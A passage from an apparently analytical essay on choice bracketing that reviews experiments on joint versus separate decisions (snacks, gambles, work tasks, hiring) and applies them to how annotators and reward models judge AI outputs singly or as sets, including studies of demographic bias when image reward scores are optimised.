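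People also seem to be poor judges of how fast they will get bored. Read and Loewenstein cite a study by Kahneman and Snell in which people ate yogurt while listening to the same piece of music on seven consecutive days. They predicted they would like both much less by the end, but they liked the yogurt more on the last day than on the first, and the music lost less of its appeal than they had expected.

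Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001) measured enjoyment directly in *Which Is Better*. Participants chose two audio tracks to hear one after the other. They liked low-variety sets most, but those who chose both tracks together were more likely to pick high-variety sets. In a second experiment, people who chose gambles together took far more with a low expected value and enjoyed the results less.

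The audio result is surprising because the tracks played consecutively, when boredom should matter most. But it may partly reflect who picked which set, because listeners with a strong favourite are likely both to choose repetition and to enjoy it.

Enjoyment at the time may not be the only measure that counts. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, discuss earlier findings that people remember varied sequences more favourably, even though they seem to enjoy them less at the time. Their re-analysis suggests that this preference in memory may come from the experience itself and not from how people made the choice. If so, someone who eats at a different restaurant every night of a holiday might enjoy the dinners slightly less but remember the holiday more fondly, and it isn't obvious that enjoyment of the dinners should matter more.

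The case against joint choice is weakest for films. A student who planned to watch a serious drama but now wants a comedy may have overestimated her taste for drama or may be giving in to a passing impulse, and her wish to switch is consistent with both. Asking people what they want at the moment of consumption favours sequential choice, because it assumes that the preference at that moment is the right one.

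If people who chose the comedy later regretted it, that could be evidence that the highbrow choice was better. But *Remedying Hyperopia* points out that much research on self-control, including the film study, starts from the premise that vices lead to regret. That premise isn't evidence that the highbrow choice was better. *Mixing virtue and vice* itself ends by leaving open which kind of choice comes closer to what people "really" want.

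In the DVD records, the difference in how long customers held "should" and "want" films shrank as they gained experience. Milkman and colleagues argue that if holding on to documentaries had been sensible, experience would not have reduced it, and they conclude that people learn to control their bias toward the present. The difference could have shrunk because customers started watching their documentaries sooner, which would support the original plan, or because they stopped ordering documentaries they were never going to watch, which would support the choice of the moment.

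For snacks eaten a week apart, sequential choice seems to be the better guide. The second thoughts, the yogurt predictions and the enjoyment ratings all support this, and varying the snacks has no long-term benefit to consider. It is still unclear which kind of choice is the better guide for films. Read and Loewenstein think joint choice is usually better when items affect each other, as with a tie and a jacket, or clam chowder followed by pasta with clam sauce.

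AI outputs could be seen together or one at a time. Four pictures on one screen are seen together, so a judge who finds four near-copies tiresome isn't underestimating the time between them. If the same four pictures go to one user over a month, or to four users who never meet, a judge who sees them side by side may object to repetition that none of the users would notice. Read and Loewenstein describe a party host who bought several brands of premium beer for her guests. The guests quickly finished one brand, which was also her own favourite, and left the others.

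In the snack study, students who predicted what they would choose in later weeks expected to pick 1.90 different snacks on average and went on to pick 1.94. Students who chose everything at once picked 2.27. None of these experiments involved AI outputs, but for outputs that people will see separately, it may be better to ask annotators what they would want on each occasion than which set looks best.

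## Gambles and work tasks decided separately or in combination

With snacks and films, it was hard to tell whether people erred by choosing jointly or by choosing separately, because tastes differ. With gambles, some combinations are better than others for anyone who prefers more money to less, so researchers can show that a person loses by deciding on each gamble separately.

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. In the small-stakes version, people make two decisions, and both results count towards their pay:

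- Decision 1: A, a sure gain of $2.40, or B, a 25% chance of gaining $10.
- Decision 2: C, a sure loss of $7.50, or D, a 75% chance of losing $10.

Many people choose A and D. They prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but they would rather gamble than accept a sure loss. The table shows what each pair of choices adds up to.

| Choices | Combined result |
|---|---|
| A with D | 25% chance of gaining $2.40, 75% chance of losing $7.60 |
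| B with C | 25% chance of gaining $2.50, 75% chance of losing $7.50 |
| A with C | Certain loss of $5.10 |
| B with D | 6.25% chance of gaining $10, 37.5% chance of breaking even, 56.25% chance of losing $10 |

Choosing B and C gives the same odds as choosing A and D, but each possible result is 10 cents better. Because the gambles are separate draws, someone who chose A and D can still finish ahead of someone who chose B and C. But B and C together give at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount.

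The 10 cents come from the first decision. B pays $2.50 on average and A pays $2.40, while C and D both cost $7.50 on average. A person who picks A gives up 10 cents to avoid a risk, then takes on an equally large risk by picking D.

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 60% of participants chose A and D when the stakes were small and real, and 73% did when the stakes were hypothetical and 100 times larger. When people saw the outcomes of the larger version already combined into two gambles, everyone chose the one equivalent to B and C.

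Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real stakes and found a weaker effect. In their laboratory, 28% chose A and D, and 11% chose B and C. If everyone had flipped a coin for each decision, about a quarter would have chosen each combination, so 28% is not far above chance. It is more telling that people chose A and D two and a half times as often as B and C, which beats it. More people chose A and D when the stakes were hypothetical.

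The other 61% chose A with C or B with D, which is little evidence of whether they combined the decisions. For example, a very cautious person would pick A and C either way. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, also point out that this kind of experiment can prove that someone is not bracketing broadly but can't prove that anyone is bracketing narrowly, because people might fail to combine their decisions in some other way or just choose carelessly.

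### Separating bracketing from taste

Ellis and Freeman ran three experiments that could detect both kinds of bracketing. Students in Canada played five rounds, and in some rounds they had two separate budgets to spend. The researchers based payment on the combined total from one randomly chosen round. In one experiment, 99 students invested money. In another, 102 divided money between two anonymous people, and in the last, 101 shopped for imaginary apples and oranges.

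In the shopping experiment, students could see from a published table how much any basket of apples and oranges would earn them. They earned more for having plenty of both. In one round, students had 30 tokens for a shop where each fruit cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. A student who chose the best basket in each shop separately would buy 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first, then 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second. Those 9 apples and 11 oranges would earn $15.96. But buying only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second gives 10 apples and 12 oranges, worth $17.56.

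In the other two experiments, Ellis and Freeman didn't know what each student wanted. One student may dislike risk more than another, and two students may have different ideas of a fair division. The researchers therefore used tests that work for a wide range of tastes.

One test is whether people's choices waste money. In one investment round, students had an account with 10 tokens, each of which could buy an asset that paid $1 if a die showed 1 to 3 or one that paid $1.20 if it showed 4 to 6. In a second account, with 16 tokens, both assets paid $1. The median student put 4 tokens on low rolls in the first account and 8 in the second. Someone who made both median choices would get $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one. By putting the whole first account on high rolls and 12 tokens of the second on low rolls, she would get $12 or $16. Only 8 of the 99 investors came within one token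 of avoiding such waste in both two-account rounds.

Another test uses the fact that students also received the first account by itself, with the same budget, in a different round. A narrow bracketer ignores the second account, so she should divide the budget the same way both times, whatever her attitude to risk. With one token of leeway, 44 of the 99 investors were consistent in every comparison of this kind.

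The test for broad bracketing compares the total from two accounts with the total from a single account. In a round with a single account, two thirds of the investors arranged to get $14 on any roll. They could also have got exactly $14 on any roll from the two accounts together, so a broad bracketer should have done that. Only 20 of the 99 investors came within one token of passing.

The table combines all the evidence on each student, allowing for two small slips. The results for the investing and dividing experiments rest on the assumption that students care equally about high and low rolls, and equally about the two strangers. The last two columns classify students by the theory that describes them best, with a penalty for theories flexible enough to fit almost any behavior.

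| Experiment | Fits narrow only | Fits broad only | Fits neither | Best described as narrow | Best described as broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 43% | 0% | 57% | 78% | 3% |
| Dividing money | 43% | 10% | 47% | 75% | 10% |
| Shopping | 40% | 15% | 45% | 67% | 28% |

These figures are from the 2020 draft. In the version Ellis and Freeman published in 2024, the ranges were 40–43% for narrow bracketing and 0–16% for broad. Across all three experiments, narrow bracketing best described 74% of students, broad bracketing 13%, and a mixture of the two 6%.

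About half the students failed both strict tests, so the 74% includes many who only roughly resemble narrow bracketers. But around 40% passed the strict narrow test, which a student choosing at random would have had at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

Few people seemed to take partial account of their other choices. In the shopping experiment, Ellis and Freeman estimated how much weight each student gave to the current shop alone, from 0 for broad bracketing to 1 for narrow. The estimates clustered at the two ends, with none between 0.25 and 0.72. This suggests that people either think of combining the budgets or don't, so the researchers describe narrow bracketing as a rule of thumb.

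A dislike of lopsided choices could also produce these results, because the best combination usually requires spending a whole budget on one thing. Ellis and Freeman relaxed the waste test to allow for this dislike, but only 9 of the 77 investors they had classified as narrow bracketers passed.

They also looked for students who had chosen their purchases in one shop by itself and then adjusted their purchases in the other to fit. Only 7 of 101 had done so in the round described above. This is a mild reason for caution about asking annotators which image to add to an existing set, because people may ignore what they have already chosen. But nobody prompted these students to look back at their earlier choices, and an annotation screen could prompt annotators to do so.

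### Fifteen more sequences

The students had to work out the best combination themselves, and some may have decided that an extra dollar or two wasn't worth the trouble. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, made the calculation almost effortless. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to decode sequences of letters into numbers. They registered their plan in advance, and 767 people completed the main experiment.

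Some workers chose between decoding 15 sequences for a total of $6 and decoding 30 for a larger total. Others had to decode 15 sequences and received a $2 completion fee. They then chose between another $4 for no more work and a larger additional payment for decoding 15 more sequences. The options had the same total work and pay in both groups, so a broad bracketer would make the same choice in either.

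Workers who saw the totals wanted $2.88 more, on average, to do the longer job. Those who saw the compulsory part separately wanted $2.07 more. A third group had the same "extra" options but no compulsory sequences, and wanted $2.31 more. Workers who saw the 15 compulsory sequences separately thus behaved much like those who had none, and the difference between $2.07 and $2.31 could be chance.

Fallucchi and Kaufmann summarise the effect as a 13–28% change in willingness to work. For this choice, the average extra pay workers wanted fell by 28% when the researchers separated both work and pay from the totals, and by 13% when they separated only the pay. In a second choice, between 30 and 45 sequences in total, the falls were about 10% and 19%.

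Fallucchi and Kaufmann think the workers were not saving mental effort, because all the numbers were on the page and the sums were no harder than 15 + 15 = 30 and $2 + $4.50 = $6.50. Someone prepared to decode dozens of sequences is unlikely to find those sums too much work. The workers also could not have been using separate goals to control themselves, since the same totals were available in both groups. The researchers conclude that the workers made a mistake.

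This is a convincing argument that workers did not deliberately skip the sums. Some may have skimmed past the line about compulsory sequences or never thought to include them, but the researchers' definition of a mistake covers those cases.

The experiment had some flaws. The researchers dropped about a quarter of the workers' sets of answers for being inconsistent. They also cut the number of choices from five to two, and accidentally told some workers about the compulsory sequences a page too early. The main result is the same with or without those workers.

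In a follow-up, the researchers described the extra sequences as coming "after" the 15 required ones, hoping workers would imagine doing them while tired. The average extra payment workers wanted rose from $2.07 to $2.27 in the first choice and from $2.70 to $2.96 in the second. Both increases could be due to chance, and the comparison is imperfect because most of the new workers took part during the pandemic.

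### Why the choices have to interact

Suppose a worker dislikes every sequence equally and wants 10 cents for each. She will ask for $1.50 to do 15 more, whether or not she has already agreed to do 15. An experiment of this kind could not show whether she brackets narrowly or broadly, because she would give the same answer either way. Now suppose she gets tired and wants 20 cents for each sequence after the fifteenth. With 15 compulsory sequences to do first, she should ask for $3 to do 15 more, but if she brackets narrowly, she will still ask for $1.50.

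Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove a general version of this. Bracketing leaves no trace in people's choices exactly when their values are additive, meaning that

U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)

for any two things X and Y that they might choose. Whichever X a person picks, Y contributes the same amount, so the best X doesn't depend on Y. This explains the choice of a tedious job. It also explains why Ellis and Freeman rewarded a mixture of fruit: if each apple and each orange had earned a fixed sum, shopping separately would have cost nothing.

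Rabin and Weizsäcker show that a narrow bracketer will choose a combination like A with D in some pair of simple decisions between gambles, unless her willingness to take a bet never depends on how much money she already has.

This is the same condition as additive set value, the assumption that kept the mixed pair of images from ranking first. A developer who adds up reward scores assumes that it makes no difference whether people judge outputs singly or together. To test that assumption, researchers would need outputs likely to affect each other's value, such as near-identical pictures or exercises on the same topic. If they used outputs that don't interact, single and set-level comparisons would agree, but this would not be evidence that they agree for sets whose items do interact.

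*A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) formally models a narrow bracketer as someone who replaces each gamble with the sure amount she would accept in its place, then combines those amounts without working out the gambles' combined odds. Suppose she values B at a sure $2 and D at a sure loss of $7. She picks A because $2.40 is more than $2, and D because losing $7 is better than losing $7.50.

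Zhang distinguishes narrow bracketing from correlation neglect, in which people consider everything together but overlook how the parts are connected. An investor with shares in two airlines brackets narrowly if she assesses each holding by itself. She neglects correlation if she assesses the whole portfolio but forgets that an oil shock would hurt both airlines. Someone comparing five answers from one chatbot could also neglect correlation by treating the answers' agreement as independent confirmation.

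In *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, Vorjohann (2020) separates narrow bracketing from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. The two are easy to confuse in experiments with gambles because what counts as a loss depends on which results a person considers together.

### When separate decisions help

Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices because it lets people take all the consequences into account. For example, many people would refuse a single bet with equal chances of winning $200 and losing $100. Someone who refuses it on 100 separate occasions gives up $5,000 on average, even though she would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money over all 100 bets.

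How often people decide can have a similar effect. Ellis and Freeman describe an experiment by Gneezy and Potters in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw returns one period at a time than when they had to decide for three periods in advance.

But Read and colleagues also argue that narrower bracketing is sometimes better. It likely helps with self-control, for example. A writer with a yearly target can excuse an idle afternoon by planning to write more next week. A target of two pages a day works because it removes that flexibility, even though some of it would be useful.

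Deciding separately also takes less effort, and the person loses little by it if the choices hardly interact. Choosing snacks for three separate weeks may be another case.

### Annotators who never receive the total

Everyone in these experiments could see both parts of the decision, and most had money at stake in the total, yet many ignored the connection between the parts. An annotator paid per label has no stake in the total and usually sees only one part, so she is even less likely to consider the whole set.

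Zhang reviews a theory by Lian that treats a person's decisions as made by several selves who share a goal but know little about each other's choices. The theory can't explain the behaviour of the Mechanical Turk workers, who had all the information on one page, but it is a fair description of a team of annotators.

But the annotators are not making a mistake. An annotator who prefers image A to image B and marks A has answered the question correctly and lost nothing, whereas a worker who does 15 extra sequences for too little pay is worse off by her own standards. If anyone is bracketing narrowly, it is the developer who adds up the resulting scores and treats the sum as the value of a set.

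The experiment on dividing money is the most similar to annotation because the students' choices affected only other people's pay. Of these students, 10% were broad bracketers, compared with 3% of those investing for themselves, a difference that could be chance. Ellis and Freeman had worried that having no personal stake would discourage broad bracketing, but it may matter less than one would expect, at least when people know, as these students did, that their choices will be combined.

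Broad bracketing was most common in the shopping experiment, which had a right answer. The researchers had not predicted this, but they suggest people may combine decisions more readily when solving a problem than when choosing what they like. Most preference annotation is closer to choosing what one likes.

The percentages don't apply to AI outputs, because combining outputs is a different task from adding up money. People can see without arithmetic that four portraits are nearly identical, and the snack choosers seem, if anything, to have paid too much attention to repetition. Checking whether ten exercises cover a syllabus takes more work, so annotators might well judge each exercise separately even when they can see the whole worksheet.

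Tversky and Kahneman's participants all chose the better option once someone else had worked out the combined odds. A worksheet might similarly come with a list of the topics each set covers, displayed next to the exercises. Annotators could still disagree about which set was better, because worksheets have no equivalent of the 10 cents that everyone wants. With a thousand cover letters, somebody would have to summarise the set before an annotator could judge it, and the judgement would then depend on what the summary included.

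## People and pictures of people selected singly or as a group

Experiments on hiring offer some of the most direct comparisons of isolated and joint choice. Chang and colleagues asked some people to pick one member of a group and others to pick several members at once, then compared how often the two sets of participants picked women. They preregistered all six experiments and recruited 3,509 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

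In the first experiment, participants filled either one vacancy or five at an imaginary technology company. They saw each candidate's photograph, latest job and years of experience. Four vacancies had two male candidates and one female candidate, and the fifth had only men, to disguise the study's purpose. In those four, the woman's experience always fell between the two men's, so anyone who chose her passed over a more experienced man.

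In another experiment, participants were asked which of 25 authors, eight of them women, high-school students should read. Everyone ranked the authors in their head. Joint choosers then named their top five, while each isolated chooser named only the author at one randomly assigned rank, from first to fifth. If both groups had ranked the authors in the same way, their answers would have included about the same share of women.

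In two experiments, participants' choices had real consequences. In one, they picked graduate students for a business pitch competition and earned a dollar if their pick's team won. In the other, they recommended speakers for an academic conference.

| Choice | Participants | Women chosen, isolated | Women chosen, joint | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology jobs | 500 | 7.4% | 18.0% | 27% |
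| Authors | 598 | 24.0% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Technology jobs, with a question about diversity afterwards | 502 | 15.3% | 21.1% | 33% |
| Technology jobs, with no mention of diversity | about half of 1,038 | 15.0% | 25.3% | 33% |
| Pitch team leader | 271 | 20.6% | 45.7% | 33% |
| Conference speakers | 600 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 33% |

Joint choosers picked more women in every comparison. The evidence is weakest for the selection of authors (p = 0.047) and the second set of technology jobs (p = 0.054), where the gaps could more easily be due to chance. The conference gap is 13.6 percentage points in the table but 16.3 in the paper's regression, so its exact size is uncertain.

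These results resemble the snack experiments, but boredom can't explain them because nobody can hire the same candidate twice. The isolated choosers also made only one selection each. The researchers formed their "groups" only by pooling many people's answers, much as developers pool preference labels.

Fatigue doesn't explain the difference either. In the *Online Supplement for "The Isolated Choice Effect"*, Chang and colleagues describe a version in which isolated choosers also made four unrelated choices, such as picking a pen. The isolated choosers still chose women only 11.7% of the time, compared with 21.1% for joint choosers.

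### Attention to the rest of the group

Chang and colleagues think people pay less attention to diversity when they choose only one person. In one hiring experiment, they asked participants how much they had considered the team's diversity. Isolated choosers averaged 3.32 on a seven-point scale and joint choosers averaged 4.03. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the gap in the share of women chosen from 6.1 percentage points to 2.0. But participants gave the ratings after choosing, so some who had picked a woman for another reason might have decided afterwards that they had considered diversity.

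The next experiment directed people's attention to diversity by having half the participants read "The company strongly values diversity" just before they chose. Among them, isolated choosers picked women 36.5% of the time and joint choosers 37.1%, so the gap almost disappeared. The message probably did more than draw attention, since participants also learned from it what their employer wanted. It raised the joint choosers' figure by 12 points, although they were supposedly thinking about diversity already.

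An experiment in the supplement is more convincing. Its 930 participants read facts about the company, including the share of employees who were women.

| Women among current employees | Women chosen, isolated | Women chosen, joint |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 15.7% | 30.5% |
| 19% | 33.3% | 29.2% |

The lower figure doubled the rate at which isolated choosers picked women but hardly affected joint choosers. A single fact about the existing group removed the gap. Isolated choosers may care about the group but have little reason to think about it when they see one vacancy. If the same is true of annotators, telling them which pictures a user already has might change which one they prefer next.

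*Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* (Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli, 2023) provides some evidence against the attention explanation. In its last experiment, joint choice raised the share of women chosen from 57% to 69%. If the effect came only from attention, a statement that the company was seeking diversity should have weakened it, as it did in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Jolles and colleagues found no clear sign that it did.

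### Biased comparisons and neglected composition

A group can end up mostly male for two reasons. People may favour men whenever they compare a man with a woman (*per-item bias*), or they may judge every comparison fairly but never consider who else is in the group (*neglect of composition*). Reward models can have the same two problems. A model may give higher scores to pictures of men, or it may score pictures of men and women equally but be unable to detect that all ten pictures in a set show men.

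One way to detect per-item bias is to swap the genders and keep everything else the same. Chang and colleagues did this with the first hiring experiment, so that most candidates were women and the man had middling experience. Isolated choosers picked him 3.2% of the time and joint choosers 9.4%. In the original version, women in the same position were picked more often, at 7.4% and 18.0%. The two versions had different participants, but the comparison gives no sign that isolated choosers were biased against women. They usually picked the most experienced candidate, who was usually a man in the original version and a woman in the swapped one.

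The conference experiment also suggests that isolated choosers neglect the composition of the group. They picked women 32.2% of the time, close to the one third expected from random choice, so they showed little sign of overall bias for or against women. Joint choosers still picked more women. Because one of the five subject areas had only male candidates, the isolated choices would produce an average of 1.3 women among five speakers, compared with 1.8 for the joint choices.

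The pitch competition is harder to interpret. Participants who made a single choice picked the woman less often than chance would predict, even though the three candidates for team leader had similar backgrounds. Some participants may have been biased against women, but the experiment had only one female candidate, so they may instead have disliked her research area or photograph.

Jolles and colleagues found much clearer bias against older job candidates. In one task, when an older and a younger candidate were tied for the most experience, participants chose the younger one 66% of the time and the older one 28%. Joint choice increased the selection of older candidates from 6.6% to 11.8% in the first of five experiments, but had no overall effect when all five were combined (4,096 participants). People who choose a whole team can still apply the same prejudice to every vacancy, and they may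 not think of age when they try to make a team diverse.

Another paper titled *The isolated choice effect* (2022), from Shenzhen University, reports a result for race similar to the one for women. Among 565 participants, isolated choosers picked a Black man over two white men 14.8% of the time, and joint choosers did so 25.9% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the paper gives two different participant totals for its eight experiments, 2,792 and 2,972.

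### What mix do people want in pictures?

In the hiring experiments, people who chose several candidates together picked more of whichever gender was scarce among the candidates. But people do not always want a balanced set. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, found that most people they asked about AI-generated pictures did not want an even gender split.

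Their 719 US participants matched the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each first answered 15 factual questions, such as how many firefighters out of ten are men. Six concerned the gender mix of CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists, and the other nine hid the purpose of the study. (Participants estimated that 79% of kindergartners were women, so they presumably took the word to mean teachers.)

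Participants then saw 11 AI-generated images, each showing ten people from one of the six categories. The number of women rose from none in the first image to ten in the last, or fell from ten to none. Participants said which mix they found appropriate.

On average, people wanted pictures to match what they believed about the world. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, the average mix they found appropriate did not differ significantly from their average estimate of the real one. For CEOs, nurses and terrorists, the mix they found appropriate was somewhat closer to an even split than their estimate was. Participants estimated that 80% of CEOs were men, for example, and wanted about 14 percentage points fewer in the pictures. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

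Of the participants, 26% chose exactly the mix they had given as their factual estimate. Only 5% chose an even split, and 12% wanted the less common gender to be the majority. About half leaned the same way as their estimate without matching it. Two thirds of those were off by one person in ten, and may have been trying to match an earlier answer they had forgotten. But this half also includes the 14% of participants who wanted all ten to be of the more common gender, although they didn't believe that was the reality.

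For firefighters, the average share of men that participants wanted was close to the average share they believed existed, partly because opposite preferences cancelled out. 37% wanted more men than they believed there were, and 28% wanted fewer. Participants' beliefs may also be wrong, so a set that satisfied them might not reflect the actual statistics. They thought about 20% of CEOs were women, while Richter and colleagues give a figure of about 10% for the largest US companies.

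The participants judged ten people in one image, so they could see the mix of people. They might care less about the mix across ten separate images. The researchers also didn't say what the pictures were for, and someone choosing photographs for a recruitment brochure may want a different mix from someone illustrating a news story.

This experiment helps define what counts as a skewed set. Someone who wants eight male CEOs and two female ones would see nothing wrong with that set, although it is far from balanced. The experiment doesn't show whether any image generator has per-item bias or neglects composition.

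As with the two images, adding up scores for single pictures can never rank such a mixed set above all the others. Only participants who wanted ten people of the same gender had a favourite set that additive scores could put first.

### Optimising one picture at a time

Reward models for images can also have per-item bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing images to raise their scores and checking whether the people in them changed too.

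The generators they used turn a text prompt and a pattern of random noise into an image. The researchers kept the generator and prompt fixed and repeatedly adjusted the noise to increase the score. They began with noise that produced a person of a particular apparent race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". In principle, the optimisation could improve the picture without changing who was in it.

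PickScore, ImageReward and HPS are reward models trained on human preferences. CLIP measures how well an image fits its prompt, and the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. As a baseline, the researchers also optimised a simple formula based on fine detail that uses no training data. The table shows how often an automatic classifier labelled the person white after optimisation.

| Score optimised | Black at the start (461 images) | Asian at the start (147) | Latino at the start (78) | White at the start (1,114) |
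|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86% | 93% | 89% | 99% |
| ImageReward | 81% | 84% | 64% | 97% |
| CLIP | 33% | 40% | 36% | 87% |
| PickScore | 8% | 31% | 24% | 78% |
| Aesthetic score | 6% | 16% | 39% | 64% |
| Fine detail (baseline) | 10% | 15% | 33% | 90% |

Optimising HPS or ImageReward made most of the people in the pictures look white. Optimising ImageReward also changed the apparent gender of more than 39% of the women to male, and optimising CLIP did so for more than 26%.

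The starting images were unusual ones that the researchers had to search for, so any large change to the noise might have made the generator produce more typical images. The baseline only partly rules this out, because it may have changed the images less. But when the researchers lowered the scores, about three quarters of the Black people in the images remained Black with both HPS and ImageReward, compared with only 12% with HPS and 15% with ImageReward when they raised the scores. This difference suggests that the scores themselves caused much of the effect.

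Each image went through this process alone, so the results concern per-item bias. In a second test that supports this interpretation, the researchers scored sets of matched pictures in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally scored pictures of white people highest, even when the prompt contained an unflattering word such as "dishonest". Some of the matched pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background.

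These results don't show that human annotators prefer pictures of white people, since PickScore also learned from human choices and its results were fairly close to the baseline. The bias in the other two models could come from the annotators, the prompts and images they saw, or the models' design.

### What the classifier can and can't measure

The percentages depend on a classifier that compares each image with averages from portraits of real people who reported their own race and gender. It must assign every image to one of eight categories, which combine four races with two genders. A generated person has no self-reported identity to check against, so Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the result as perceived similarity.

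The classifier also uses CLIP to represent the images. CLIP is one of the scores under test, and PickScore and HPS are built from it. A change in lighting or style could therefore affect both the reward and the apparent race. The researchers considered measuring skin tone instead, but found it highly sensitive to lighting and shadow.

Even under the baseline, the classifier labelled a third of the Latino people white after optimisation. Some of these images may really have changed, and others may have been borderline cases. Small differences in the table are therefore hard to interpret, especially with only 78 Latino images. But the results for HPS and ImageReward are so far above the baseline that classification errors seem unlikely to explain them entirely.

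### Why fair scores may not be enough

The reward models also tended to score men higher for jobs that men dominate and women higher for jobs that women dominate. Richter and colleagues' participants wanted a realistic mix, but if every picture of a male CEO gets a higher score, optimising each picture separately pushes all the pictures toward showing men.

Removing the bias wouldn't necessarily produce a better mix, because equal scores leave the generator's existing proportions unchanged, as in the two-image example. A developer could compensate by adding a bonus to the scores of pictures of women. If 90% of the generator's CEOs are men, a bonus of 0.08 at β = 0.1 would reduce their share to about 80%, and a bonus of 0.22 would reduce it to 50%. But the right bonus depends on the generator. If 60% of another generator's CEOs are men, the same 0.08 would reduce their share to about 40%.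 The bonus is a deliberate per-item bias that offsets the generator's proportions and doesn't reflect the quality of individual pictures.

Corrections of this kind can also spoil individual pictures. Richter and colleagues describe how Google's attempt to diversify Gemini's images led to pictures of Indigenous people in German uniforms from the Second World War.

A generator that produces the right proportions on average won't always produce them in each batch. If it draws men 80% of the time and makes each picture independently, a batch of ten will contain exactly eight men only 30% of the time, and about 11% of batches will contain no women at all. To get two women in every batch, the generator has to take the other pictures in the batch into account.

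## What studies of inconsistent annotators have and have not tested

No published study appears to have repeated the hiring experiments with AI outputs, although one may exist outside the machine-learning literature. Such a study would have people compare outputs from one pool two at a time, have the same people or a randomly assigned group choose whole sets from that pool, and check whether the results conflict.

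Researchers have written a good deal about annotators who contradict themselves, and some of the findings are alarming. Answers can conflict for several reasons. With *noise*, a person answers the same question differently on another day. With *format dependence*, the answer changes with the form of the question, for example when a rating replaces a choice. With *neglect of the set*, a person compares single outputs consistently, but would choose differently if she knew which outputs would arrive together. Only neglect of the set is specifically a problem about sets, and even perfectly reliable annotators can have it, so inconsistency alone is not evidence that single judgements misrepresent what people want from sets.

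### People who judged sets of AI outputs

In a few studies, people have judged whole sets of outputs, usually to check whether a new training method produces more variety. In *ImageReFL* (2025), annotators compared two rows of images and said which row was more diverse, which matched the caption better and which was more appealing. They did not say which row they would rather receive. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), annotators were told to pick the more diverse of two sets of five texts, which tests whether people can see the variety but not whether they want it.

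In *DreamBlend* (2024), people chose between two images in one study and between two collections of four images in another. The question also changed, from overall preference to diversity, so people could prefer one method's single images and find another method's collections more diverse without contradicting themselves.

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) asked participants, for each of nine prompts, whether they preferred the set of images generated from the original prompt or the set from a version rewritten to reduce stereotypes. Earlier in the interview, participants had commented on other images one at a time but had not chosen between them. The study therefore can't show whether choices between single images would have favored the same sets.

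The most suggestive result comes from *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026). Participants read two sets of notes on ableist language, one by a person and one by an AI model. They agreed about equally with both sentence by sentence, but when asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI model, 23.4% chose the person and 32.7% had no preference. The paper suggests that the AI model's notes may have seemed more coherent or better formatted when taken together.

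Participants rated their agreement with single notes and then stated a preference between whole sets. Someone can agree with two explanations and still prefer one, so a direct comparison of the two notes on a single sentence might already have shown the AI model's lead. Format dependence could therefore explain the whole result, which looks like a preference over sets that doesn't show up in judgements of the items.

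### The same answers rated and ranked

The best-known study of format dependence is *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a seven-point scale. Another 13 saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. Across 500 pairs, these preferences differed from the direct comparisons about 59% of the time.

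| What the ratings implied | Choosers said equal | Choosers preferred the first answer | Choosers preferred the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. For 45% of the pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners for only 14.2% of the pairs, and the same winner for 27.3%.

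Different people used each method, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, which Bansal and colleagues measured separately. One worker's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1%, so ratings and choices disagreed about as much as different people's choices did. The comparison is rough, because pooling several workers' answers affects agreement, but it means the 59% is only weak evidence that the format changed what people preferred.

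A later stage of the study gives better evidence. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained reward model's selections won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two did about equally well.

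It's unclear why people who rated answers and people who compared them had different preferences. The paper's abstract reports that raters favoured dense answers and people making comparisons favoured accurate ones. But in the paper's example, the people making comparisons preferred the denser answer and the raters marked it down.

Other studies find that the format matters. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues got conflicting results when 250 people rated AI and human art and 102 people chose between them. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared interfaces for judging text summaries and image colours, and found that people declared indifference more often with some list interfaces than with a pairwise one.

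None of these participants chose a set of outputs. Asking people to choose a set means showing them more outputs at once, which may change their answers for reasons unrelated to how the outputs combine.

### Answers that change from one day to the next

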